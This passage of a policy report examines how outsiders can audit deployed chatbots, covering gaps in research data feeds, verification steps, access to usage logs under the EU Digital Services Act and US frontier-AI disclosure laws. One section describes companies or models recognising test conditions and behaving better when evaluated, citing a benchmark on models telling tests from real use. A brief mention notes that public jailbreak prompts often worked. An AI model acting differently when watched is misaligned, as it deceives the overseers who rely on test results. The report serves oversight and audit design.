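### Research data that leaves things out

An assessor who studies records supplied by a company faces a different problem, since the records may be genuine but incomplete. The best measurement of this comes from social media, where EU law already requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared what users see on Instagram and TikTok with what the platforms' research APIs return.

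Bekavac and Mayer set up two artificial accounts that showed an interest in politics. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US presidential election, and the other through TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, over 4,000 posts. They then looked for the same posts through the official research APIs.

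They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. TikTok's research API offered about 17% of the data fields that a browser receives, according to an earlier count from 2023, and Meta's offered 42%, according to a count on one Instagram post. The names of some missing Instagram fields suggest that they cover fact-checks, content warnings and reduced distribution. A researcher would need these fields to study how the platform handles harmful posts.

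The Instagram figure mainly reflects a rule that gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the cut-off to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the same posts. The worst of the problem was therefore fixable, but Meta decided when to fix it and could presumably change the rule again.

The research APIs also leave out stories and live streams. Posts that users delete or moderators remove disappear too, and these are not a random sample. By early March 2025, only 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Meta also allowed only 1,000 queries a week. Two accounts with political interests cannot represent everyone's feed, but the missing formats and query limits affect every researcher.

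A research feed of chatbot conversations could easily have the same gaps. A company might leave out deleted chats, temporary chats, teenagers' accounts and any conversation that a filter interrupted, citing a plausible privacy reason for each. The remaining conversations would make the product look safer than it is. The feed might also omit the model version or the filter's decision, so researchers couldn't tell why an answer was bad. A legal duty to provide "usage data" should therefore list the exclusions it allows and require the company to publish how many conversations each one removes.

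Checking for gaps in a research feed is harder with chatbots than with social media because conversations are private, but an assessor can create test conversations and look for them in the feed. Suppose a company says that its feed is a random 1% of all conversations, and the assessor's test accounts have had 1,000 conversations. About ten should appear in the feed. If the sample is random as described, the chance that none appears is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004).

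### When the company or the model recognises a test

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen as a warning about testing products only before release. The carmaker's software recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test ended. A chatbot company could do something similar at very little cost by recognising well-known test questions, or an assessor's account, and sending those requests to a better or more cautious model. Cai and colleagues point out that this defeats any check based on known prompts, though they describe it as a possibility and do not report catching a company doing it. Final answers alone may not reveal the switch, as in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation study.

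The model can also recognise a test without any help from the company. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Each company's newest closed model did better than its older ones, so later models are probably better still.

This measures whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. It does not show that they think about the difference unprompted, or that they act differently when they do. But an assessor usually cannot rule that out, so a good test score is weaker evidence. Records of real use do not have this weakness, because they show the replies users actually got, even if the model sometimes mistook a user for a tester.

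### A procedure for checking

No single check covers all these failures, but an assessor can combine several. Most of the steps below need the company's cooperation, but the assessor can use covert accounts and donated conversations to check whether the company has been honest.

1. Fix the version. The version identifier in the access specification has to refer to a dated version that the company will not alter, and the company says which share of the public's conversations that version handles. A name that ends in "latest" will not do.

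2. Get a signed version record. It lists hashes of the weights, system instructions and filters, along with the tools, temperature and reasoning settings. The company's digital signature does not make the record true, but it stops the company from quietly rewriting it later. Attestation can confirm the parts that run in sealed hardware. Some APIs already return a code called a system fingerprint with each answer, and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) treats a change of code in mid-conversation as a possible sign of a silent switch. The provider supplies that code, though, so a constant value proves little.

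3. Require a change log. The company records every change to any of those parts, with the date, the reason and the share of users affected. Assessors can compare the log with changes they detect themselves. An unexplained jump in log-probabilities is a good reason to ask questions, even though it may turn out to be new hardware.

4. Use covert test accounts. The assessor opens ordinary accounts, repeats part of the test in the public app and compares the results with those from the research endpoint. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and setting off their bot detection. At that rate the 40,000 messages in the earlier example of distressed users would take 33 days, but 40 of its 400 scripts, run five times with the filters on, would take only 40 hours. Companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the app, so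 the assessor needs permission that does not reveal which accounts are involved.

5. Repeat a reference test. The assessor runs the same test every month and keeps some questions secret, so that the company cannot prepare for them. Kaplan recommends first comparing two runs of an unchanged system, to learn how much the results vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4% of 1,000 separate test conversations. Two runs would differ by more than 1.7 percentage points about one time in twenty even if nothing had changed, so a rise to 5.5% is not yet evidence of anything. Monthly tests at that standard would also produce at least one false alarm in a year 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12), so the assessor should rerun any test that raises an alarm before accusing the company.

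6. Compare with donated conversations. Volunteers share their chat histories, and the assessor checks whether those chats resemble the test scripts, whether the system behaved similarly in both, and whether the research feed treats such conversations as it should. Volunteers are not typical users, so their chats cannot show how common a problem is. They can show that a problem exists which the official data missed.

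If the app and the research endpoint still give different results after these checks, the assessor should report the app's result as the finding about the product. The endpoint's result may help explain it.

### Test software and audit cards

Assessors can compare results across companies only if they ran the same test in the same way. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute, helps them do this. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of inputs, a "solver" that sets how the inputs are put to the model and which tools the model may use, and a "scorer" that marks the output. The program saves the settings, full transcripts and marks in a standard log. Another team can run the same test on a different model, or read the transcripts and dispute the marking.

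A shared format also lets people build tools that work on any test written in it. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to accept any Inspect-compatible test, so the writer of a test about self-harm can also measure how easily models recognise it as a test. But Inspect normally reaches a commercial model through an API, and the log records the model name the tester requested. Two identical logs may therefore come from different systems, neither of which is the public app.

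In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, which are short structured statements of who the auditors were, what they set out to examine, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A reader can then see, for example, that one company's good result came from three weeks with the deployed system and another's from four days with an API. For chatbots, the entry on access should also give the version identifier, the reasoning setting and the dates, and state whether the auditors tested the app or the API and whether the company knew which accounts were theirs.

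## Getting data on how people use the systems

An audit card shows how a chatbot did in a test, but not how often real users run into the problem tested. In 2024 researchers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about US elections, including wrong polling places. Google then stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, Nicholas (2024) pointed out that nobody outside Google could judge whether the restriction did more good than harm. That depended on how many people asked Gemini about elections and what they asked, and only Google had those records.

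### Proposals for opening the records

Nicholas proposed that users donate their chats to researchers, and that companies publish statistics on sensitive uses such as medical questions and test ways to let researchers analyse the logs directly. Donation would work best through an API that lets users see exactly what they are sharing and withdraw it later. The company could vet researchers, with help from neutral third parties, but it should have no power to approve their findings before publication.

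Companies could take questions from outside experts and publish statistics in response. If someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials could ask how many people use the chatbot to diagnose that disease. The company might struggle to answer, because people who have the disease, are curious about it or are testing the chatbot after reading the news can all type the same question. Logs often lack this context. For example, a request for an email demanding repayment of a debt could come from a fraudster or from someone with a colleague who hasn't paid them back.

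Companies have commercial reasons to keep logs private, in addition to protecting their users' privacy. Nicholas cites a team at Berkeley that spent about $300 training a model on 70,000 conversations people had shared online. The team estimated, using GPT-4 as the judge, that the model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, proposed something more permanent. They reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These shares are rough because the researchers identified the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

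Their remedy is to treat telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps of its own operation, somewhat like trading data in financial markets. For high-risk uses, a company would run a secure API with three feeds:

- event logs, with random noise added to protect individuals;
- traces, which record the steps the system took between a user's request and its answer;
- manifests, which list the model's version, training methods and known limitations.

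With all three, a researcher could connect a change in behaviour to a change in the model. Verified academics would get samples of limited size, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits.

Strauss and colleagues expect this to take little effort because companies already use monitoring tools that store traces in similar formats. That seems optimistic, because the format is probably the easy part. The traces contain what users typed, so somebody would still have to remove personal details. Strauss and colleagues also compare the scheme to the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions. Those reports go to a government office under strict confidentiality, so the comparison supports access for regulators much better than access for academics.

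### What companies now publish

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company had published meaningful figures on how people used its chatbot, apart from some very general research by Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published a good deal.

Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. It starts with a random sample of conversations, a million in the first large study. A Claude model reads each one and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the descriptions. Claude gives each group a title and a summary and sorts the groups into broader categories. The system then drops any group that comes from too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private details. Anthropic's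 analysts work with the groups and do not need to read the chats.

The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In the first report, about 37% of the conversations matched computing and mathematical work. That figure includes conversations with people who aren't programmers, such as students who ask for help with code. Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that used the API. Anthropic added a sample of API traffic to the index in September 2025.

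That same month OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, based on more than a million conversations. Software removed personal details, and AI models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection. The sample left out business accounts, users who said they were under 18, deleted chats and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. These exclusions are reasonable for privacy, but they mean the 1.9% figure omits personal conversations that users later deleted and those of minors who gave their real age.

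In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly.

Anthropic publishes the index's aggregated data, so outsiders can recalculate the shares, but they cannot draw a different sample, recategorise the same conversations or count the AI classifier's errors. Both companies tested their methods. Clio recovered the mix of topics in about 19,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, though these are probably tidier than real ones. OpenAI compared its classifiers with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users may not be typical of ChatGPT's.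 Clio's minimum group size also removes the rarest uses, which can include some of the most serious harms.

The companies also choose which questions to study. Two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company published its figure on suicidal planning. No rule required it to publish the figure or to update it the next year using the same method.

### Counting a rare behaviour

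Suppose a regulator wants to check the 0.15% independently, with an error of no more than a tenth of the true value, at 95% confidence. If someone could classify every user perfectly, the size of the sample would be:

users needed = (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of users who show the behaviour. With p = 0.0015, the required sample is about 256,000 users, of whom about 384 would show it. The capped samples that Strauss and colleagues would give academics could easily be too small, since a cap of 10,000 users would leave about 15 cases.

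Nobody can read the chats of 256,000 people, so a classifier has to do it. Say that it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of those who do not. The share of users it flags is:

0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985 ≈ 0.0113, or 1.13%

That is more than seven times the true figure. In the sample, the classifier flags about 2,900 people, but only about 346 of them (12%) show the behaviour. The rest are false alarms, such as a novelist working on a sad scene or a nurse asking about overdoses.

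Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for them:

corrected share = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers it gives (0.011335 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the right answer. But the correction takes the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the true specificity is 99.1% but the analyst uses 99%, the classifier flags 1.03% of users and the corrected share falls to about 0.04%.

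| True specificity | Share flagged | Corrected share, if the analyst assumes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.23% | 0.26% |
| 99.0% | 1.13% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
| 99.2% | 0.93% | Below zero, which is impossible |

An analyst would need to label about 38,000 ordinary users by hand to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, and the table shows that this is not nearly precise enough. False alarms also add random variation, so even if the analyst knew both error rates exactly, a sample of 256,000 users would give a margin of error of about 31% of the true value. Getting back to 10% would take about 2.4 million users.

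A cheaper way is to have clinicians read the flagged conversations. They would read about 2,900 users' chats, confirm about 346 cases and divide by the sensitivity, which gives 384 again. The specificity no longer affects the estimate, because the clinicians have removed the false alarms. A mistake about the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the sensitivity is really 80% and the analyst assumes 90%, the estimate would be 0.13% instead of 0.15%.

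Statistics alone are not enough for studying rare harms, so outsiders need permission for a few qualified people to read a few thousand real conversations. A company that publishes a figure like 0.15% should also publish the definition it used, the classifier's error rates and how many flagged cases people checked. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a rise to 0.26% the next year means that many more users are in danger or only that the classifier got slightly worse.

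### Company-run queries, secure data rooms and donated chats

The clinicians' reading is also a good test of the different ways to give outsiders usage data.

| | Company-run queries | Secure data room | Donated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the chats | The company's staff or software | Outsiders, on a system that controls what they take out | Researchers |
| Main privacy risk | Low, if the company releases only totals | Text can identify people even without their names | Donors may share more than they meant to, including details about other people |
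| Main source of bias | The company chooses the data and can change the product during the study | The company chooses what goes into the room | Donors differ from other users |
| Use for a 0.15% behaviour | Good, if outsiders can check the classifier | Best, if clinicians may read the text | Poor for counting, useful for checking |

In company-run queries, researchers send in a question and the company sends back the result. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. Meta worked with about two dozen prominent researchers to study its platforms around the 2020 US election. An independent analysis later found that the results made the platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms for the election and the published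 research didn't say so. The project's official observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Pierri and colleagues found that some platforms still preferred this model when the EU's new access rules came up.

In a data room, outsiders write the analysis themselves. The strictest kind, often called a clean room, lets them compute totals but never shows them the raw data. OpenAI used one in its 2025 study to link ChatGPT use to people's occupations. Clean rooms protect users well, but clinicians could not read flagged chats in one. They would need a room where they can read the text but not copy it. Nicholas was unsure in 2024 whether any of these methods protected chat users well enough. The company also supplies the data in the room, so it can leave conversations out. Bekavac and Mayer found similar gaps in social media platforms' research APIs.

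Consent is clearest when users donate their data, either by downloading their chats and handing them over or by installing a browser extension that records what they see. Nicholas checked five major chatbots in 2024 and found that only ChatGPT let users download their chats, though Claude has since added an export option. Extensions break when a company redesigns its website, and they do not work in phone apps. WildChat offered free use of GPT-4, for which OpenAI normally charged, to people who agreed to share their conversations. It found that publicly known jailbreak prompts worked about 70% of the time.

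Someone planning suicide is probably less likely than most users to donate the chat. Donated samples can also be too small for studying rare behaviour. Among 1,000 donors, a researcher would expect one or two cases of a behaviour found in 0.15% of users, and would have a 22% chance of finding none. Researchers can, however, ask donors questions, which they can't do with logs alone. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 volunteers used ChatGPT and reported how lonely they felt.

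The best arrangement is probably to use a data room for counting and donated chats for checking the counts. Clinicians could label donated conversations, and the company could run its classifier on them without seeing the labels. That would give outsiders some idea of the classifier's sensitivity, which is otherwise very hard to measure because missed cases are so rare among the users it did not flag (about one in 6,600 in the example).

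### Access that companies withdrew

Voluntary access has a poor record in social media. Twitter (now X) gave academics free access to its data for years, but under Elon Musk it ended the programme and pointed researchers to paid plans. In 2021 Facebook shut down the Ad Observer, a New York University browser extension that let volunteers send researchers the political adverts they saw. Volunteers had consented, the code was public, and an independent audit had checked its privacy and security. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service and conflicted with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC replied that the order did not forbid the project and criticised Facebook for using privacy as a pretext. Facebook also ended a similar project on Instagram by the German group AlgorithmWatch, citing EU privacy law.

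AI companies could do the same with the data they now publish, so Nicholas asked lawmakers to protect researchers who collect donated chats in good faith, even without the company's permission.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU has gone furthest in making access a legal right. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The article has separate routes for public and non-public data.

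Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not have to belong to a university. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks. The Act's list of such risks includes harm to elections, public health and children.

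Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, which would include records of private use. Here a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides. The route opened in October 2025, together with an online portal for applications. It works like this:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, requires this before an application. Companies should also publish catalogues of the data they hold, though under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers may ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.

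2. The researcher applies through the portal. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and meet conditions on independence, funding and security like those for public data. They also have to commit to publishing their results, as the Croatian regulator explains in HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*.

3. A regulator assesses the application. Researchers can apply to their own country's regulator, which gives a first opinion and forwards the application to the country where the company has its EU base. For most of the largest companies that is Ireland.

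4. The regulator in that country makes the full assessment. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.

5. The company can ask for changes within 15 days, if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request. Mediation may follow.

6. The researcher gets access under agreed terms. The regulator keeps watch and can end the access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

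In *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the Irish law firm Matheson calls the process novel and challenging for everyone involved, since the regulator has to weigh a company's claims about secrecy and security and judge whether a research project would help people understand a systemic risk. Pierri and colleagues add that researchers often need data to win the grant that would pay for the long work of applying for data.

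### Results so far

The route to non-public data has produced very little so far. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how a regulator rejected their application. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Matheson wrote at about that time that Ireland's regulator had not yet sent a reasoned request. By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine reported that AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That may be the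 first use of this route to study generative AI.

There is more evidence on access to public data, most of it from X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's reasons. For the first five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three people worked on applications part-time, and X often took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It also rejected researchers for being outside the EU, which the law does not allow.

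Under the Commission's decision, no company may charge researchers a fee that restricts their access, and none may forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from the website). According to *Digital Services Act*, a 2026 commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission also treats a wait of more than two months as undue delay.

Courts can be faster. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free and unlimited API access to public data until the end of June for research on the Hungarian election. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) note in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the court let the researchers sue in their own country. The group had lost an earlier case about the German election because it waited too long to sue.

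In July the Commission accepted X's promises to allow scraping, speed up its vetting and make API access free. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warned that few details were public and that X's court challenge could still change its obligations. Samuel also cited a tracker on which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. The tracker listed no case of X granting direct access. Researchers with bad experiences may be more likely to report them, but even X's own figure of 4.7% is very low. X made these promises almost three years after the duty began.

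### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot covered by the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to the end of March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

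The legal category fits ChatGPT awkwardly. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website. But people also use it to draft letters or talk about a divorce, often without any web search. The European Commission called it a "hybrid service" and did not say whether researchers can request data on those conversations.

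OpenAI's duty to assess risks from its service and "related systems" can arguably be read broadly. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission used similar words when it announced that it could now investigate the functions behind the service and any related system. The risks it listed include harm to children and to users' mental well-being, which are at least as likely to arise in a long personal chat as in a web search.

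Earlier designations suggest the opposite. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. Nicholas also noted in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot might legally count as private communication, which would put it outside Article 40. That argument seems weaker for a chatbot than for WhatsApp, since the user is talking to the company's own product. But OpenAI has good reason to make it, and a court may have to decide.

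A narrow reading would let OpenAI change how much of ChatGPT is open to researchers by changing when the product searches the web. That reading would also exclude many of the conversations behind the 0.15% figure, because a person who tells ChatGPT that they want to die may never trigger a search.

The public data route will probably be of limited use here, because ChatGPT does not normally show one user's chats to another. It might still help researchers who want to send many test questions through the public app, though it is unclear whether answers that ChatGPT writes on request count as publicly accessible data. To get records of real use, researchers will need to go through the Irish regulator under Article 40(4). An applicant who wants to study distressed users could request conversations with and without a web search as two separate datasets, so that the rest of the request can still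 go ahead if OpenAI wins the argument about chats.

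## Requiring companies to publish regular reports

Researchers who want records from ChatGPT have to apply to a regulator and wait. A publication duty requires the developer to publish certain facts, so anyone can read them without applying. But the developer also writes the report, so what it reveals depends heavily on how precisely the law lists the required contents and on the penalty for leaving something out.

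### Who must publish what

In the United States, these duties come from three nearly identical state laws. New York first passed a harsher version of its RAISE Act, then rewrote it in 2026 to match California's SB 53 more closely. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three.

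The state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The EU AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model and adds duties for models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold.

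| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | All providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk |
| Public documents | Safety framework; a report on each model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format | Summary of training content |
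| When | Framework reviewed yearly, changes published within 30 days; model report by the day of release | The same | The same | At release; every six months if training continues |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

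California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it does not. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe how it "handles" them, while California's bill requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The difference may matter in court, because a page of general intentions could arguably satisfy California's wording.

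A smaller frontier developer's report on each model doesn't have to include any safety information. It has to give only the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far they involved outside evaluators, and what else they did under the framework. In all three states, the fines for missing or non-compliant documents apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no such fine.

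The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most harms that ordinary users might worry about. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to thousands of distressed people, one at a time, the harm would not qualify, and the developer could comply with all three laws without mentioning it.

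The EU rules cover more kinds of harm, but most of the information they require goes to officials rather than the public. Providers must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on their models, according to a Commission statement quoted by Help Net Security. Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish shortened versions only when needed to assess or reduce those risks. As a result, European officials can learn more than Californian ones, but the public may learn less about safety than it does in California.

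The maximum penalties also differ widely. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $600 million in the EU.

### What a useful report contains

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards once a model can complete 40% of a set of tasks in planning laboratory work. The developer then reports that its new model "remained below the threshold". That probably satisfies the state laws, which require a summary of results. But if the test had 40 tasks and the model completed 12, the score is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The test was too small to show whether the model is below the threshold, and a reader could work that out only if the report gave the number of tasks.

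A useful report would state, for each result, which version was tested, whether the filters were on, how many attempts the model had, how many tasks there were and who marked the answers. The framework has to state its thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Where the company has removed something, it should describe the kind of information, such as "the names of two pathogens", rather than just writing "confidential", and say what harm it fears from publishing it.

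Reports should also describe how the company wants its model to behave. Otherwise someone who sees a chatbot refuse a medical question cannot tell whether that is a fault or a policy. This was one of four proposals that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor had just vetoed, and wanted to set out what they could both support:

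- **Capabilities in development.** When a company first sees that a model has a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, the public should hear of it. The company would not have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming it.
- **Intended behaviour.** Companies should publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as Anthropic does with its constitution and OpenAI with its model spec.
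- **Safety cases.** Companies should publish their argument for why a model will follow those principles, or at least why it will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact it, and no regulator would have to approve it.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks should be safe from retaliation.

California and Illinois have adopted the fourth proposal but have not fully adopted the others. The summaries of risk assessments are a partial substitute for a safety case, but they list tests and results without making an argument whose weak steps others could look for. The state laws require companies to state "intended uses", which are not the same as intended behaviour. As for capabilities in development, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries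 are confidential, so the public may not hear of a capability until the company starts selling it.

That gap matters because Kokotajlo and Ball worried mainly that the public would argue over AI policy without knowing what companies had already built. But rivals or hostile governments could learn from an early announcement that something is possible and worth copying. Leaving out the company's name helps only slightly when so few companies could have done it.

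### Fixed fields and machine-readable formats

Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a format that software can read. California and New York do not, according to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that the requirement is meant to help people verify claims about models.

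A machine-readable format will not make reports comparable by itself, because a file can still hold a page of vague prose and the Act does not list common fields. Two developers could both comply with files that no program can usefully compare. Companies' custom labels weakened the XBRL system for financial accounts in much the same way.

Reports would be more useful if they all had the same fields. If every report gave the number of tasks, the score, the state of the filters and the number of days outside testers had, a reader could compare ten models in a few minutes. An empty field is also easier to notice than a missing paragraph, and readers could compare a company's successive reports to see whether it had dropped a test.

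Companies can also fill in a report's fields without disclosing much. If a field recorded only whether outside evaluators took part, a company that gave them an afternoon and one that gave them five weeks would both enter yes. A form written in 2026 will also have no field for a danger discovered in 2027.

A standard form can avoid most of this by including fields for quantities and explanations, and by letting a company answer "not tested" with a reason. New York is probably best placed to write one. RAISE creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar general power over what companies publish.

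### What companies have published so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of what companies disclose. Its team gives each company one point for every yes-or-no indicator it satisfies, out of 100. The indicators cover how the company built its model, the model itself, and how the model is distributed and used. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, then rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025.

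Companies' scores varied widely around the 2025 average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The Frontier Model Forum members that the team scored, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one. If that is right, publicity alone will not raise their scores much further.

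The index is a limited measure of safety. It counts whether a company disclosed something, so a company that openly reports poor testing gets the same point as one that reports good testing. It also gives minor and major indicators equal weight. The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is best read as a baseline for what companies published when few laws required them to.

Training-data summaries are the first real test of a publication duty for AI. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, and the AI Office supplied a mandatory template. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) explains that the template has three sections and that companies must describe the types of content, sources and collection methods. The duty also applies to open-source models. Someone who substantially modifies another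 company's model only has to describe the data used for the modification.

Seven months later, the largest developers had published almost no such summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, built a framework for grading the summaries but found only five to grade. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and the Swiss AI project's for Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary that followed the template, though some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

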